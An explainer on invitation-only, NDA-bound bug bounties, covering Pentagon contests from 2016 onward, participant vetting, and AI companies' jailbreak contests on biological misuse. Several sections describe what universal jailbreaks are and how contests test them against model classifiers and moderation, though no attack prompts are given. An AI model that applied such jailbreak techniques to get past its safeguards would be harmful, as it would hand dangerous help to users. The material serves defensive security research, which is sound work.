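# Closed, NDA-bound vulnerability contests on non-public government and AI systems

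## What a closed vulnerability contest is

A closed vulnerability contest pays selected outsiders to look for flaws in a system the public cannot inspect, on condition that they keep what they learn confidential. In January 2017 the US Department of Defense opened one on an internal tool that moves files between its sensitive networks, and 80 vetted researchers spent more than 2,500 hours on it, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Hack the Pentagon* (2017). They attacked a replica of the tool, Nafeesa Syeed reported for Bloomberg. AI companies have used the same format since 2024 to test the protections around their language models.

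Security professionals more often call a closed vulnerability contest a private or invitation-only bug bounty. "Contest" is a loose term, since some of these programmes run for a few weeks and others have no end date. For example, OpenAI (2026) turned its contest on biological misuse into an ongoing private programme in July 2026.

### The basic terms

A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines the term broadly to include weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls as well as in software. This definition comes from *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), an order to federal civilian agencies about how to receive vulnerability reports from the public.

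A *bug bounty* is a programme that pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Defense Digital Service, the Pentagon office that runs bug bounties, describes a bounty in *Hack the Pentagon* as a "time-boxed assessment", meaning it has a fixed start and finish. A system's owner may open a bounty to everyone or restrict it to researchers the owner has chosen, and a closed contest is a restricted bounty.

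A *vulnerability disclosure programme* is a standing channel, usually unpaid, through which anyone may report a flaw under published rules. CISA's 2020 directive to federal agencies sets rules that are nearly the opposite of a closed contest's. An agency must authorise the general public to test, not just vetted people or US citizens, and must accept anonymous reports. It may ask a reporter to stay silent only for a reasonable, limited period. The directive does not cover national security systems or certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so their owners are free to choose a closed format.

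Official definitions of a disclosure programme differ. In a memorandum of the same day, the White House budget office counted open reporting, paid bounties and penetration tests as disclosure programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*. CISA separates disclosure programmes from bounties. This narrower usage is more helpful because the two differ in who may take part and whether anyone is paid.

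In a *penetration test*, evaluators imitate real attackers and try to get around a system's security features. According to the *penetration testing* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, this often means "real attacks on real systems and data", and testers work under specific constraints, sometimes with the system's design documents, source code and manuals. A *red team* plays the adversary against a whole organisation. The federal security control on red team exercises, reproduced by ATO Pathways, includes attempts to trick staff by email, telephone or conversation, and also covers how well the organisation defends itself. AI companies use *red team* more loosely for anyone who tries to draw forbidden output from a model.

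A *non-disclosure agreement* (NDA) is a contract that forbids a participant from revealing specified information. The terms in OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) cover all prompts, completions (the model's answers), findings and communications. Participants in private programmes on commercial bounty platforms are often not allowed to reveal that the programme exists, according to *If your bug bounty program is private, why do you have it* (2018), an essay by a researcher who had reported flaws through several of these platforms.

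*Coordinated disclosure* is the usual practice in software security. The finder reports a flaw privately, the owner gets a limited time to repair it, and then the details are made public. An NDA with no end date removes the last step, which is where closed contests depart from official advice. In July 2026, five agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom told software suppliers to avoid blanket restrictions such as NDAs, in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). A footnote makes an exception for government-off-the-shelf software, which governments have made for their own use. For this software, the agencies recommend non-public disclosure. A closed contest on a military network is therefore consistent with the guidance, but one on a commercial product is harder to reconcile with it.

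### When the flaw is in a model's behaviour

These definitions were developed for software and fit AI models poorly. The standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities defines a vulnerability as something that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that it lets someone read data they should not, alter it, or take the service down. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent may do none of these. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose the wider term *flaw* for any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design.

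They also point out that everyone expects a model to make mistakes, so a single bad output proves little. In their example, a spam filter vendor has almost no use for a report that one unwanted email got through, but would find a simple recipe for getting any email through very useful.

The AI counterpart of that recipe is the *universal jailbreak*. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, the layers that stop it from giving harmful help. These range from training the model to refuse to separate classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of such classifiers, defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably bypasses safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information.

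Each part of that definition addresses a worry about amateurs making weapons, and a trick that extracts one alarming paragraph satisfies no part of it. Someone without training in chemistry cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so the technique has to be reliable. Making a weapon takes many steps, so the technique has to work on nearly all the questions along the way. General knowledge is already available in libraries, so the answers have to be specific.

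Before paying for a universal jailbreak, an organiser needs a way to test for one, usually a fixed list of forbidden questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 contest asked for one prompt that would get all ten of its questions answered from a fresh chat without setting off moderation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes later testing with eight questions, in which an answer counted if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model with no safeguards. In a contest, "universal" therefore means universal over a short list that the organiser wrote, and how far the result generalises depends on how well that list represents the domain.

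### Four forms of outside testing

An owner who wants outsiders to test a system has four main arrangements to choose from.

| | Who may test | What they can see | What the owner pays for | What testers may say afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Penetration test** | A hired firm or team | What the owner hands over, sometimes including source code | The work, usually by time | What the contract allows, usually nothing in public |
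| **Open bug bounty** | Anyone who accepts the rules | What an ordinary user can reach | Each valid flaw | Depends on the rules; often the details, after repair |
| **Disclosure programme** | Anyone, often anonymously | Mostly systems reachable from the internet | Usually nothing | The details, after a limited time for repair |
| **Closed contest** | Invited or accepted applicants | What the owner opens to them, such as an internal system, a replica or a new safeguard | Each valid flaw, or a set goal such as a universal jailbreak | Only what the NDA allows |

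A closed contest pays by result, like an open bounty, but uses selected testers and keeps the work confidential, like a penetration test. Mark Kuhr, a founder of Synack, which ran the 2017 contest, presented payment by result as the main attraction. In FedScoop's *Pentagon hackers-for-hire take just 4 hours to find critical vulnerability*, he complained that ordinary contractors are paid by the hour however many flaws they find. Kuhr was selling the alternative, which also has a weakness, because a participant who expects to find nothing can stop after an hour, while a hired tester has to complete the job.

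An organization can use several of these forms at once. OpenAI was using at least three in late 2026. It offered independent researchers up to $172,000, including bonuses, for flaws in software such as ChatGPT and its programming interface, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). It also brought in an outside firm, Cathedral Systems, to help test its infrastructure, an arrangement close to a penetration test, according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*. Its third program was a contest on biological misuse, which had a top reward of $50,000 and required an NDA. Only this contest depended on the model's output.

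### Why invite outsiders at all

A non-public system still needs outside testing because a determined intruder may reach it. Until then, only the people who built and run the system ever examine it. Passing researchers sometimes report what they notice on a public website, but they can't see an internal network.

The people who build a system also tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they designed it. CERT writes in its guide, a standard reference on coordinated disclosure, that vendors "have no monopoly" on finding flaws in their own products. The designers of the Pentagon's file-transfer tool, for example, built it to prevent certain actions. The organisers set the researchers those same actions as goals, and Kuhr told FedScoop that the researchers achieved them in a very short time.

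A more mundane reason is that specialists are scarce. According to Syeed, the Pentagon's testing director reported in January 2017 that demand for red teams had more than doubled in a few years, while many of their members had left for better pay in the private sector. A contest lets an owner bring in these specialists for a few weeks, including some who would never take a government job.

### Why refuse an open bounty

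None of this explains why the owner should not simply invite everyone. Four risks weigh against it.

Sensitive data is the most familiar reason to close a contest. A tester who breaks into a personnel database can read the records, so a successful test is a breach, and the owner has to trust whoever carried it out. Testing on a replica filled with dummy data removes much of this danger, but the replica costs money to build, and its design may be sensitive too.

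Live systems can also be fragile. Dark Reading's *Private, Public, or Hybrid* reports that owners fear an application will not withstand the volume of testing that an open invitation brings, and calls the worry valid but addressable. The Pentagon's public programmes forbid denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site until it fails, according to CNN's *Why the Pentagon wants people to hack it* (2017). Such rules help, but they do not prevent accidents, which matter more on a system that relays military orders than on a recruiting site.

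Testing reveals secrets to participants even when no data leaks. They need to know something about how the system works, and by the end they also know of weaknesses in it, some still unfixed. Kuhr said officials in 2017 were especially concerned about the discoveries "falling into the hands of the adversary".

Harmful model outputs are a danger specific to AI. With ordinary software, a tester can usually prove a flaw and stop there, and CISA advises owners to limit exploitation to the minimum needed to confirm it. But to prove a jailbreak, a tester has to get the model to produce the harmful answer itself, in enough detail to earn a score. An open contest on biological weapons would ask strangers to produce and submit dangerous text, and anyone who saw a winning prompt could copy it.

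There are also administrative reasons to keep a contest closed. Paying for flaws can attract more poor reports, and a small group is easier to answer properly. HackerOne's *Understanding Public and Private Bug Bounties and Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* recommends private programmes for sensitive assets, for new assets that need testing before release, and for owners who want particular expertise. HackerOne sells both private and public programmes, and it acknowledges that public ones generally bring more submissions and better coverage.

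That concession is the main argument against closure. Attackers can look for flaws without being invited, and the July 2026 guidance warns that they may find the same flaw on their own, so a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk. The 2018 essay goes further and calls private bounties good for the platforms' revenue and otherwise harmful. The objection is strongest for a product the public already uses, because customers are exposed to flaws they have not heard about. It is weaker for an internal network, because members of the public could do nothing to protect themselves if they learned of a flaw there.

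### Three AI targets

"Non-public" can refer to three different things when the system is an AI model, and reports of such contests often run them together.

One possible target is an unreleased model. Almost everything about it is confidential, including its capabilities, and participants would see answers that nobody outside the company has seen. The contests that Anthropic announced in 2024 and OpenAI announced in 2025 and 2026 are not described as targeting an unreleased model.

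An unreleased safeguard on a released model is a narrower target. The public already has the model, and the company wants to know whether a new protective layer holds before switching it on. In the contest described in Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, for example, invited participants got early access to a safety system that the company had not yet deployed. The contest mainly needs to protect knowledge of how the filter behaves. Its results also do not automatically carry over to later versions of the safeguard. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype in Anthropic's contest put robustness first and refused substantially more requests than later versions did.

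The remaining case is a private test of a released model. GPT-5 was already on sale when OpenAI's contest on it began in September 2025. Any customer could try to jailbreak it at the same time as the participants without signing an NDA, though also without the official questions or a prize. In such a contest, the NDA covers only the test and its findings. It gives the company time to fix a flaw, but only until someone else finds the same technique.

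Companies change hosted models without showing users a version number, so it is easy to lose track of which system a contest tested. Cattell and colleagues note that nobody outside the company can reproduce a problem once the company has repaired it. A usable record of a contest therefore has to list the model, the safeguards around it and the dates.

### The course of a contest

A closed contest goes through much the same steps whether the target is a military network or a chatbot. The owner admits the participants, binds them to confidentiality and authorises them to test. The authorisation normally consists of a *scope*, the written list of what they may and may not touch, and a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against those who follow the rules. The participants then test the system and report what they find. The owner, or a platform working for it, grades each report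 for validity, duplication and severity, a step called *triage*, then pays for the valid ones and repairs the flaws. Finally, the owner has to interpret the result, which is awkward if nobody found anything.

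## How the Pentagon moved from public websites to internal systems

The Pentagon let outside hackers test its public websites before its internal systems. Chris Lynch, then director of Defense Digital Service, told FedScoop that his office had planned to begin with something "seemingly innocuous", prove that the building "did not, in fact, melt down", and then go slightly deeper. The first contest opened in April 2016, and the first on an internal system followed less than nine months later.

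### Hack the Pentagon, 2016

Even the contest on public websites met internal objections. Alex Romero was security chief of Defense Media Activity, the agency responsible for the websites in the first contest. In Fisher's *‘Drive It Like You Stole It’* (2021), an oral history of bug bounties, he recalls asking his lawyers about seven months beforehand whether he could hold a bug bounty. They called it a horrible idea. To overcome such objections, the programme's manager, Lisa Wiswell, drafted a memo for the Defense Secretary's signature telling the agency to cooperate.

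Hack the Pentagon ran from 18 April to 12 May 2016 on five public websites, including defense.gov. According to the Department of Defense's *“Hack the Pentagon” Fact Sheet* (2016), 1,410 people took part and sent in 1,189 reports, the first of them 13 minutes after the start. HackerOne, which ran the contest, helped filter out duplicates and other noise, leaving 138 valid and distinct flaws. According to Akamai, which shielded some of the sites from attack traffic, more than 250 people reported something, but only 58 earned any money, between $100 and $15,000 each.

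The total of 138 partly reflects how easy the organisers made the task. They opened with three sites and added two more when so many people signed up. According to Akamai, the additions gave less skilled hackers a chance to find flaws on outdated and poorly configured domains. Traffic from the participants overwhelmed one site in less than a day, and it recovered only after Akamai put a filter in front of it.

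The contract cost $150,000, or just under $1,100 per flaw, and about half of the money went to the participants. In a statement that the Belfer Center republished, Defense Secretary Ash Carter said that the department's usual method, hiring an outside firm for a security audit, would have cost more than $1 million. *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, an account by the U.S. Digital Service, repeats the figure as the department's own estimate.

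That estimate is untested, because the department did not hire a firm to audit the same five sites at the same time. Carter, who was announcing the success of his own programme, does not explain how the department arrived at $1 million, and neither does USDS. The two figures also cover different things. The $150,000 was the contract price and left out the cost of the department's own staff, who held daily calls, settled legal questions and stood by to repair flaws. An auditor's fee also covers examining parts of a site where it finds no flaws, which hackers working for rewards may skip.

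The sites' testing history offers somewhat better evidence. USDS reports that earlier penetration tests had missed the 138 flaws, and Romero says his team had run many such tests because it did not want the hackers to embarrass it. But because the contest came after those tests, it could find only what they had left behind. A fair comparison would have needed a hired firm to test the sites after the contest and look for flaws the hackers had missed.

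The price advantage later shrank. By October 2022, system owners could expect to pay $250,000 to $800,000 per bounty, depending on the complexity and scope of the work and whether the contest was public or private, according to Defense Digital Service's *Hack the Pentagon & Bug Bounty 101* (2022). The top of that range is not far below the price of the audit that bounties were supposed to undercut, though harder targets may explain much of the rise.

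### Two contracts for two kinds of system

In October 2016 the department announced contracts with two companies for further contests, Defense Daily reported. SecurityWeek put the contracts' combined value at $7 million. HackerOne's contract covered public-facing websites, such as those for military recruiting. Synack's covered sensitive internal systems, and only highly vetted researchers from Synack's own community could register for its contests, according to USDS's *Hacking the Pentagon*.

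Each contract set the terms in advance and let any part of the department order a contest when it wanted one, so the sums are budgets for a series of contests. Synack's contract was worth $4 million over three years, Syeed reported, which leaves about $3 million for HackerOne. The department did not say how much of Synack's $4 million the first internal contest used. Lynch said his office had not yet picked any targets when the contracts were awarded.

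### From a recruiting site to an internal network

HackerOne's next contest, Hack the Army, ran from 30 November to 21 December 2016. The Army wanted to know whether hackers could steal sensitive personnel records through its public websites, and Federal News Network reported that they could.

HackerOne's *Hack The Army Results Are In* lists 371 eligible participants, 25 of them government employees. They submitted 416 reports, the first within five minutes, and about 118 were unique and actionable. Rewards totaled roughly $100,000. Nextgov's *The Army has been hacked -- and is happy about it* (2017) puts the number of participants who submitted reports at 179, fewer than half.

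The most serious finding combined two flaws that let a researcher get from goarmy.com, the Army's recruiting site, to an internal Defense Department website that requires special credentials. The researcher went through an open proxy, a server that forwards requests and should have blocked this one. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Army Pays 100K in Bug Bounties*, HackerOne says that neither flaw was particularly interesting alone, and that the researcher reached the internal network "without even knowing it".

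The department had divided the two contracts by whether systems were public or internal, but this finding shows that an attacker could get from one kind to the other. A contest on a public website could therefore accidentally become a test of an internal network, with participants whom nobody had chosen for that work. In 2019, the department held a later contest, Hack the Proxy, on the equipment between its public and internal systems. HackerOne's hackers found flaws of up to high severity in the department's proxies and virtual private networks, according to Rivers (2019), in *DoD Concludes ‘Hack the Proxy’ Ethical Hacking Effort*.

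### The first internal contest, 2017

Synack's contest began on 11 January 2017, three weeks after Hack the Army closed, and ended on 7 February. It targeted the file-transfer tool, which connects several networks, some of them classified. Synack's Mark Kuhr told FedScoop that many people had thought a crowd was the wrong choice for such a system and wanted traditional defence contractors instead.

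The organisers asked the researchers to get around the tool's protections, pull data out of a network they should not have been able to reach, and take control of the system. Wiswell had put the department's analysts on standby but told them that probably nothing would turn up for a week. The first report arrived within hours. Kuhr said that the researchers found their first critical flaw in four hours, and that Synack verified it and handed it to the government within the first 24 hours.

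Kuhr had a service to sell, but Wiswell, who worked for the government, confirmed the speed and told Syeed that it had surprised her. That speed is the best public evidence that the tool had serious problems. Wesley Wineberg, a participant, told Syeed that he thought some parts of the system were well designed and others "quite weak".

The researchers spent 2,500 hours over four weeks, a little over 30 hours each, so most of them probably did the work part-time. One of them, Pete Yaworski, worked as a computer engineer for the Ontario government by day and hunted for flaws at night, according to CNN. The biggest reward was $30,000, twice the highest in Hack the Pentagon.

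Almost everything else stayed secret. Nobody involved spoke to reporters until the contest was over. Synack and its researchers could not describe the flaws or say how many there were, and Kuhr would only say "we found more than we expected". The U.S. Digital Service reported "a number of extremely critical issues" to Congress. After Hack the Pentagon, by contrast, the department published an exact count within about five weeks.

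### What the researchers attacked

Press accounts disagree about what the Pentagon simulated for the 2017 contest. Syeed describes a simulated "file transfer mechanism", and GovTech Review's *Pentagon uses crowd to plug security gaps* also describes a single simulated mechanism. Air & Space Forces Magazine, summarising Syeed's report, calls it a simulated version of the department's network. FedScoop and CNN say there were two systems.

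Lynch is the best source, because his office built the copies. He told FedScoop that the team had picked two systems and set up two "completely different environments". The U.S. Digital Service names only one target, the file-transfer mechanism. That mechanism may have consisted of two systems, which is plausible for a tool that links separate networks, and Syeed writes at one point that the office replicated the "file transfer systems", in the plural. Or the second system may have had a different purpose and the department may never have named it. The public record does not show which explanation is right. The "network" is probably a loose name for the whole replica.

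The accounts also differ over dates. CNN calls the contest a three-month project that ended in February, although it was open for only four weeks. The longer figure may include preparation. Lynch said that building the copies took a lot of planning and that for a couple of weeks he doubted they would be ready. C4ISRNET's *Hack the Pentagon II finds vulnerability in secure DoD systems* (2017) reports that the department commissioned Synack in spring 2016 to test public web applications, but in the other accounts HackerOne handled the public sites and Synack's contract dates from September.

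Most accounts describe the target as a copy or a simulation. Syeed states that the hackers got no direct access to operational networks, and Lynch's description of the copies supports her. CNN and the U.S. Digital Service do not mention a copy, and CNN's report that the hackers "dove into critical systems" could suggest that they attacked the real system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's statement that the hackers "breached a file transfer system" refers to the replica. The flaws mattered because the real tool presumably had them too, and the department said it was fixing them.

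### More contests and a bigger budget

Later in 2017 HackerOne ran Hack the Air Force, which paid out more than $130,000. The U.S. Air Force called it the first federal bug bounty open to international hackers, and 33 of its participants came from outside the United States. That claim leaves out Synack's closed contest in January, which had already used Canadian, Australian and British hackers, so it is true only of contests that outsiders could apply to join.

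In October 2018 the department signed new contracts with HackerOne, Synack and a third company, Bugcrowd. Nextgov's *DOD Invests $34 Million in Hack the Pentagon Expansion* (2018) describes the $34 million as an investment in the programme, while Defense One's *DOD awards new bug bounty contracts* (2018) more precisely calls it a ceiling on what the department could order. The contracts ran for three years and added hardware and physical systems as targets, according to FedScoop's *DOD expands Hack the Pentagon program to cover hardware, systems*. They also allowed testing throughout a product's life, whereas earlier contests had tested a finished system for a few weeks.

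Public contests continued alongside the private ones. In the second Hack the Army, from 9 October to 15 November 2019, 52 hackers tested more than 60 public web assets, found 146 valid flaws and earned more than $275,000 (Paganini, 2020, *Hack the Army bug bounty program paid $275,000 in rewards*). ITPro's *US launches “Hack the Army 3.0” bug bounty program* reports that by the launch of the third Hack the Army, Defense Digital Service had run 14 public bounties and 10 private ones on sensitive internal systems. Closed contests had become a regular part of the programme, making up about two in five bounties.

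By October 2022 the total had passed 40. The office's guide for system owners from that month lists internal networks among the possible targets and gives sections of NIPRNet, the department's unclassified internal network, as its example. It does not mention classified networks. The file-transfer tool that Synack's researchers attacked in 2017 served both classified and unclassified networks, but they worked on a copy that held no classified data.

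### Closed entry on open systems, and the reverse

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopted the format in December 2021 with Hack DHS. It vetted the researchers but had them test external systems, at least in the first phase. In that phase, 450 researchers found at least 122 flaws, 27 of them critical, and earned $125,600 in total, with a maximum of $5,000 per flaw, according to Nextgov's *‘Hack DHS’ Program Identifies 122 Vulnerabilities Across Networks* (2022).

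Two more phases followed, and the contest ended in February 2023. CISA's *VDP Platform Bug Bounty Fact Sheet* (2024) reports that one flaw would have let an attacker bypass security on the department's official website, and that the researchers found flaws that traditional testing had missed. As with Hack the Pentagon, this shows that the contest added something to earlier tests, but not whether keeping the contest closed helped.

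From 4 to 11 July 2022, the Defense Department's Hack U.S. contest paid hackers from anywhere in the world for critical and high-severity flaws in systems already covered by its disclosure programme, according to HackerOne's *Announcing the Results of Hack U.S*. The 267 participants submitted 648 reports, of which 349 were actionable. The contest paid out its whole $110,000 pool, with $75,000 in rewards and $35,000 in bonuses, according to SecurityWeek.

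The best-documented contests compare as follows.

| Contest | Target | Participants | Valid findings | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hack the Pentagon**, 2016 | Five public websites | 1,410 | 138 of 1,189 reports | $150,000 in all |
| **Hack the Army**, 2016 | Public Army websites | 371 | About 118 of 416 reports | About $100,000 in rewards |
| **Synack's first contest**, 2017 | Copies of internal systems | About 80 | Not disclosed | Top reward $30,000; total not disclosed |
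| **Second Hack the Army**, 2019 | More than 60 public web assets | 52 | 146 | Over $275,000 in rewards |
| **Hack DHS**, first phase, 2021–22 | External DHS systems | 450 | At least 122 | $125,600 in rewards |
| **Hack U.S.**, 2022 | Systems in the disclosure programme | 267 | 349 of 648 reports | $110,000 in rewards and bonuses |

Of these three contests, Hack U.S. had the most open entry and the largest share of useful reports. About 54 per cent of its reports were actionable, against 28 per cent in the first Hack the Army and 12 per cent in Hack the Pentagon. These figures do not support the fear that open entry brings a flood of useless reports, which is often why owners close a contest.

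Factors other than openness probably explain the difference. Hack U.S. covered hundreds of thousands of assets, so two participants were less likely to report the same flaw than in a contest covering five websites. It paid only for serious flaws, which discouraged trivial reports, and nearly half of its participants had already reported to the disclosure programme. "Actionable" may also be a looser standard than "valid and unique". Still, the result is evidence that an owner can open a contest to anyone without being overwhelmed by unusable reports.

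Outsiders cannot tell from the figures whether the closed format works better, because the department withheld the results of its first internal contest. Accounts of the public contests give the number of flaws found but not the hours worked, while accounts of the 2017 contest give only the hours. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what a flaw cost in the closed contest, or whether 80 vetted researchers found more in a month than an open crowd would have. They also cannot check whether the live tool had every flaw found in the copy.

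USDS reported in 2017 that more than 2,000 researchers had found more than 400 distinct flaws in public websites and internal systems, but it did not give separate figures for the two. The 2022 guide says that bounties had uncovered zero-days (flaws unknown to a product's maker) and ways around the smart cards that staff use to log in, but it does not say which contests found them.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

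The last new Pentagon contest with a clear public announcement was partly closed. In December 2023 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which had absorbed Defense Digital Service the year before, launched a year-long bounty. Invited researchers tested the office's own public websites through Bugcrowd, and the organisers planned to let the public join later, according to CDAO's *Continuous Bounty* (2023). In less than 72 hours, the office could also have researchers looking for one specific critical flaw across all of the department's public systems.

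CDAO called this continuous bounty the first of its kind in the department, although according to SecurityWeek's *Hack the Pentagon 3.0 Bug Bounty Program to Focus on Facility Control*, Bugcrowd had run a year-long hardware programme starting in 2018. The office had the option to extend the new bounty into 2025.

By then the people who ran the contests were leaving. The Daily Beast's *Elite Pentagon Unit Resigns En Masse After Clashing With DOGE* reported that nearly everyone at Defense Digital Service was resigning in spring 2025 after clashes with the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body led by Elon Musk. CDAO was to take over many of the unit's duties, according to TechRadar's *The entire Pentagon defense technology team is resigning*, but DefenseScoop found that CDAO was also losing senior leaders and technical staff.

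It is unclear whether the department has held a contest since. In August 2026, Defense Digital Service's web page still invited parts of the department to request a bug bounty, but it named no contest from 2025 or 2026. The page is undated and may have stayed up after the staff who wrote it left. But the 2017 contest became public only after it ended, and a later contest on an internal system could have stayed secret.

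The department still accepts reports through its open disclosure programme. In February 2026 it received a critical one from researchers who had used internet archives to find old database files that potentially held personal information, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Bug Bytes February 2026* (2026).

### What the organisers learned

Much of the organisers' advice is about what to do before a contest opens. Wiswell told Fisher that anyone planning one should talk to the lawyers first, because a bounty authorises people to do something that would otherwise be a felony. In 2016 the department's lawyers also had to decide how the department could pay rewards, how to handle background checks and whether government employees could collect a bounty.

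Katie Moussouris, then at HackerOne, advised the department to test its own systems first, and Wiswell brought in the military's cyber units to do so. This testing was meant to find the easy vulnerabilities before the department paid outsiders to report them.

The organisers also had to plan for accidents by participants. They agreed beforehand whom to alert if someone strayed out of scope and the department needed to defend itself at once. Moussouris recalls that in a few cases researchers found a way further into the network and wanted to follow it to show how serious it was. She and others had to persuade them to stop.

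The Pentagon also needed a way to handle flaws that people noticed outside the contest. Alex Rice of HackerOne says his company added a disclosure programme to its proposal at a late stage for this purpose. The programme has since processed more than 50,000 reports, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center, so it may have mattered more than the contest.

Defense Digital Service's *The Hack the Pentagon Bug Bounty Playbook* (2022) describes the twelve-week routine the office had developed from its experience. In the first four weeks, the system's owner agrees on the rules and scope with the company running the contest, checks that researchers will be able to connect, and learns to use the reporting system. The contest runs for the next four weeks, while the organisers track the reward money and the owner repairs flaws as reports come in. The last four weeks are for reviewing the results and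 finishing the repairs.

USDS particularly stressed having repair staff ready before the first report arrives. After a contest, a group of outsiders knows ways into the system until someone fixes the flaws. In 2016 the department had a team ready, and it had fixed all 138 flaws a little more than a month after the contest.

The internal system seems to have taken longer to fix. The U.S. Digital Service's 2017 account describes the file-transfer tool's flaws as "undergoing remediation" about four months after Synack's contest ended. The account appears to date from around June, since it mentions that month's Air Force contest as still in progress. The wording may have been out of date, or the tool may have been harder to change than a website. The standby analysts and the 24-hour handover had ensured only that the department learned of the flaws quickly.

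## Choosing and vetting the participants

Because participants learn of flaws before the owner can fix them, organisers must decide whom to trust before testing starts. The process can involve up to seven steps: an eligibility rule, proof of identity, a background check, a skills test, agreement to rules of conduct, limits on access, and removal of anyone who breaks the rules.

### Eligibility

Eligibility rules exclude whole groups before anyone vets an individual. When advertising for people to test public-sector systems, Synack accepts only citizens of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand). In a more general advertisement, Synack instead bars anyone who lives in a place under US export, payment or trade restrictions. Its examples include Iran, North Korea, China and Russia. A Chinese citizen living in Germany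 could therefore apply to join Synack's general pool but could not test public-sector systems.

A residence rule helps a company avoid making payments that breach sanctions, and it keeps out people whom a hostile government could easily pressure. But neither residence nor citizenship is strong evidence of honesty, and a Canadian in debt can sell what he learns as easily as anyone else. The general advertisement also excludes staff and contractors of other bug bounty companies, presumably to keep competitors from learning about Synack's customers.

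France had the narrowest eligibility rule. In January 2019 its armed forces minister, Florence Parly, announced a bug bounty for hackers recruited within the military's cyber operational reserve, according to *French Armed Forces Ministry launches a Bug Bounty program* (2019) by YesWeHack, the French company that supplied the platform. The armed forces had already recruited these hackers, so they presumably knew who they were. The drawback was that the pool was small. An overview by the Ministère des Armées, the French defence ministry, counts 270 cyber reservists in 2020, including those in a second category, the citizen reserve. The ministry and YesWeHack also hoped that the bounty would train the reservists, and a system owner with that aim may accept fewer findings.

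Singapore's defence ministry used the same platform in October 2025 but invited vetted researchers from anywhere in the world, according to YesWeHack (2025). Its contest covered websites and other systems that anyone could already reach over the internet, so excluding foreigners would have protected little. The French state is similarly permissive with its civilian services. According to DINUM, the state's digital directorate, hackers can register with YesWeHack and report flaws in FranceConnect (the state's login service) or Tchap (its messaging service) once their profile has passed a check.

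### Proof of identity

HackerOne now requires every researcher to pass an identity check before reporting a flaw to a paid programme, according to HackerOne's *ID Verification*. Unpaid disclosure programmes are exempt. Until recently, many paid programmes accepted reports from people who hadn't proved who they were. The researcher photographs a physical document, such as a passport or driving licence, and may also have to take a selfie. An outside company, Veriff, handles the check, which researchers must repeat every year.

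HackerOne introduced the rule between July and September 2026, according to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026). Tony Lee, who runs the company's operations, says it did so because the number of reports rose sharply in February 2026, when people began using AI to produce them. In the third quarter, the company received 130 per cent more reports than a year earlier. It had long checked identities before paying rewards, as Cyber Security News points out in *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions*, but now checks them before the first report.

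Bugcrowd introduced a similar rule for its managed bounties in May 2026, after finding that people were using several accounts to get around bans and to spread out large numbers of poor reports. Bugcrowd intends to run its check only once, whereas HackerOne's lapses after 12 months.

These companies wanted to reduce spam, but a closed contest has another reason to check identity. An organiser who knows a participant's real name can enforce an NDA against them and stop them from returning under a new name after a ban. However, the check does not show what a participant intends, and a foreign agent with a genuine passport will pass it. A researcher can also pass and then lend the account to someone else. HackerOne can ask a researcher to verify again at any time, which makes lending riskier but does not prevent it.

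The system's owner may never learn the researchers' names. HackerOne does not let a programme's staff see a researcher's verification status, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* encourage anyone who prefers anonymity to report under a pseudonym. In the Pentagon's 2017 contest, Synack withheld the researchers' identities even from the government. Its co-founder Mark Kuhr told FedScoop that this was to protect their privacy. The department had set what Kuhr called "loose constraints" on countries of origin and left the rest of the vetting to Synack. Without the researchers' names, the department could not check them against its own intelligence files.

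### Background checks

HackerOne requires a criminal background check, among other conditions, for a status called Clear. It offers the check only to researchers who have earned at least $15,000 in rewards and have high enough scores for their past reports.

Singapore uses this status to vet researchers who test its critical government systems. In August 2021 its government technology agency, GovTech, opened a standing rewards programme that covered Singpass, the national digital identity service, and other critical systems. According to GovTech's *Factsheet about Government Crowdsourced Vulnerability Discovery Programmes*, the programme is open to researchers with Clear status and to local researchers whom the government invites. Newcomers from abroad therefore have to earn $15,000 elsewhere before they can take part.

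Synack runs its own checks on researchers. In a talk published by Stanford eCorner (2016), a Synack speaker said that the company had researchers in 40 countries and needed many outside firms to help verify them. Checks across so many countries are uneven, because a search can find only what each country's courts and police have recorded and are willing to release. Even a perfect search misses people who have never been caught or have not leaked before, and a company that relies on one may turn away a skilled hacker over an old conviction that has little bearing on the work.

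A behavioural interview may pick up some of what the records miss. Synack lists it as the fourth of five steps: a résumé review, a technical assessment, the background and identity check, the interview, and training. In *Building Trust with a Vetted Team of Security Researchers*, Synack reports that fewer than 10 per cent of applicants have historically got through. That figure does not show how well Synack selects people, because a company could reject as many applicants at random. The number of admitted researchers who later broke Synack's rules would be a better measure, but Synack does not give it.

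### Tests of skill

A skill test mainly saves the owner time by reducing the number of worthless reports, and it also lowers the chance that a clumsy participant breaks something. Synack says applicants can skip its résumé review if they have a referral from one of the up to 20 members it honours each year for helping its community. A personal recommendation is useful evidence of trustworthiness, but people tend to recommend others like themselves, so a pool that grows by referral may end up with many people who attack systems in the same way.

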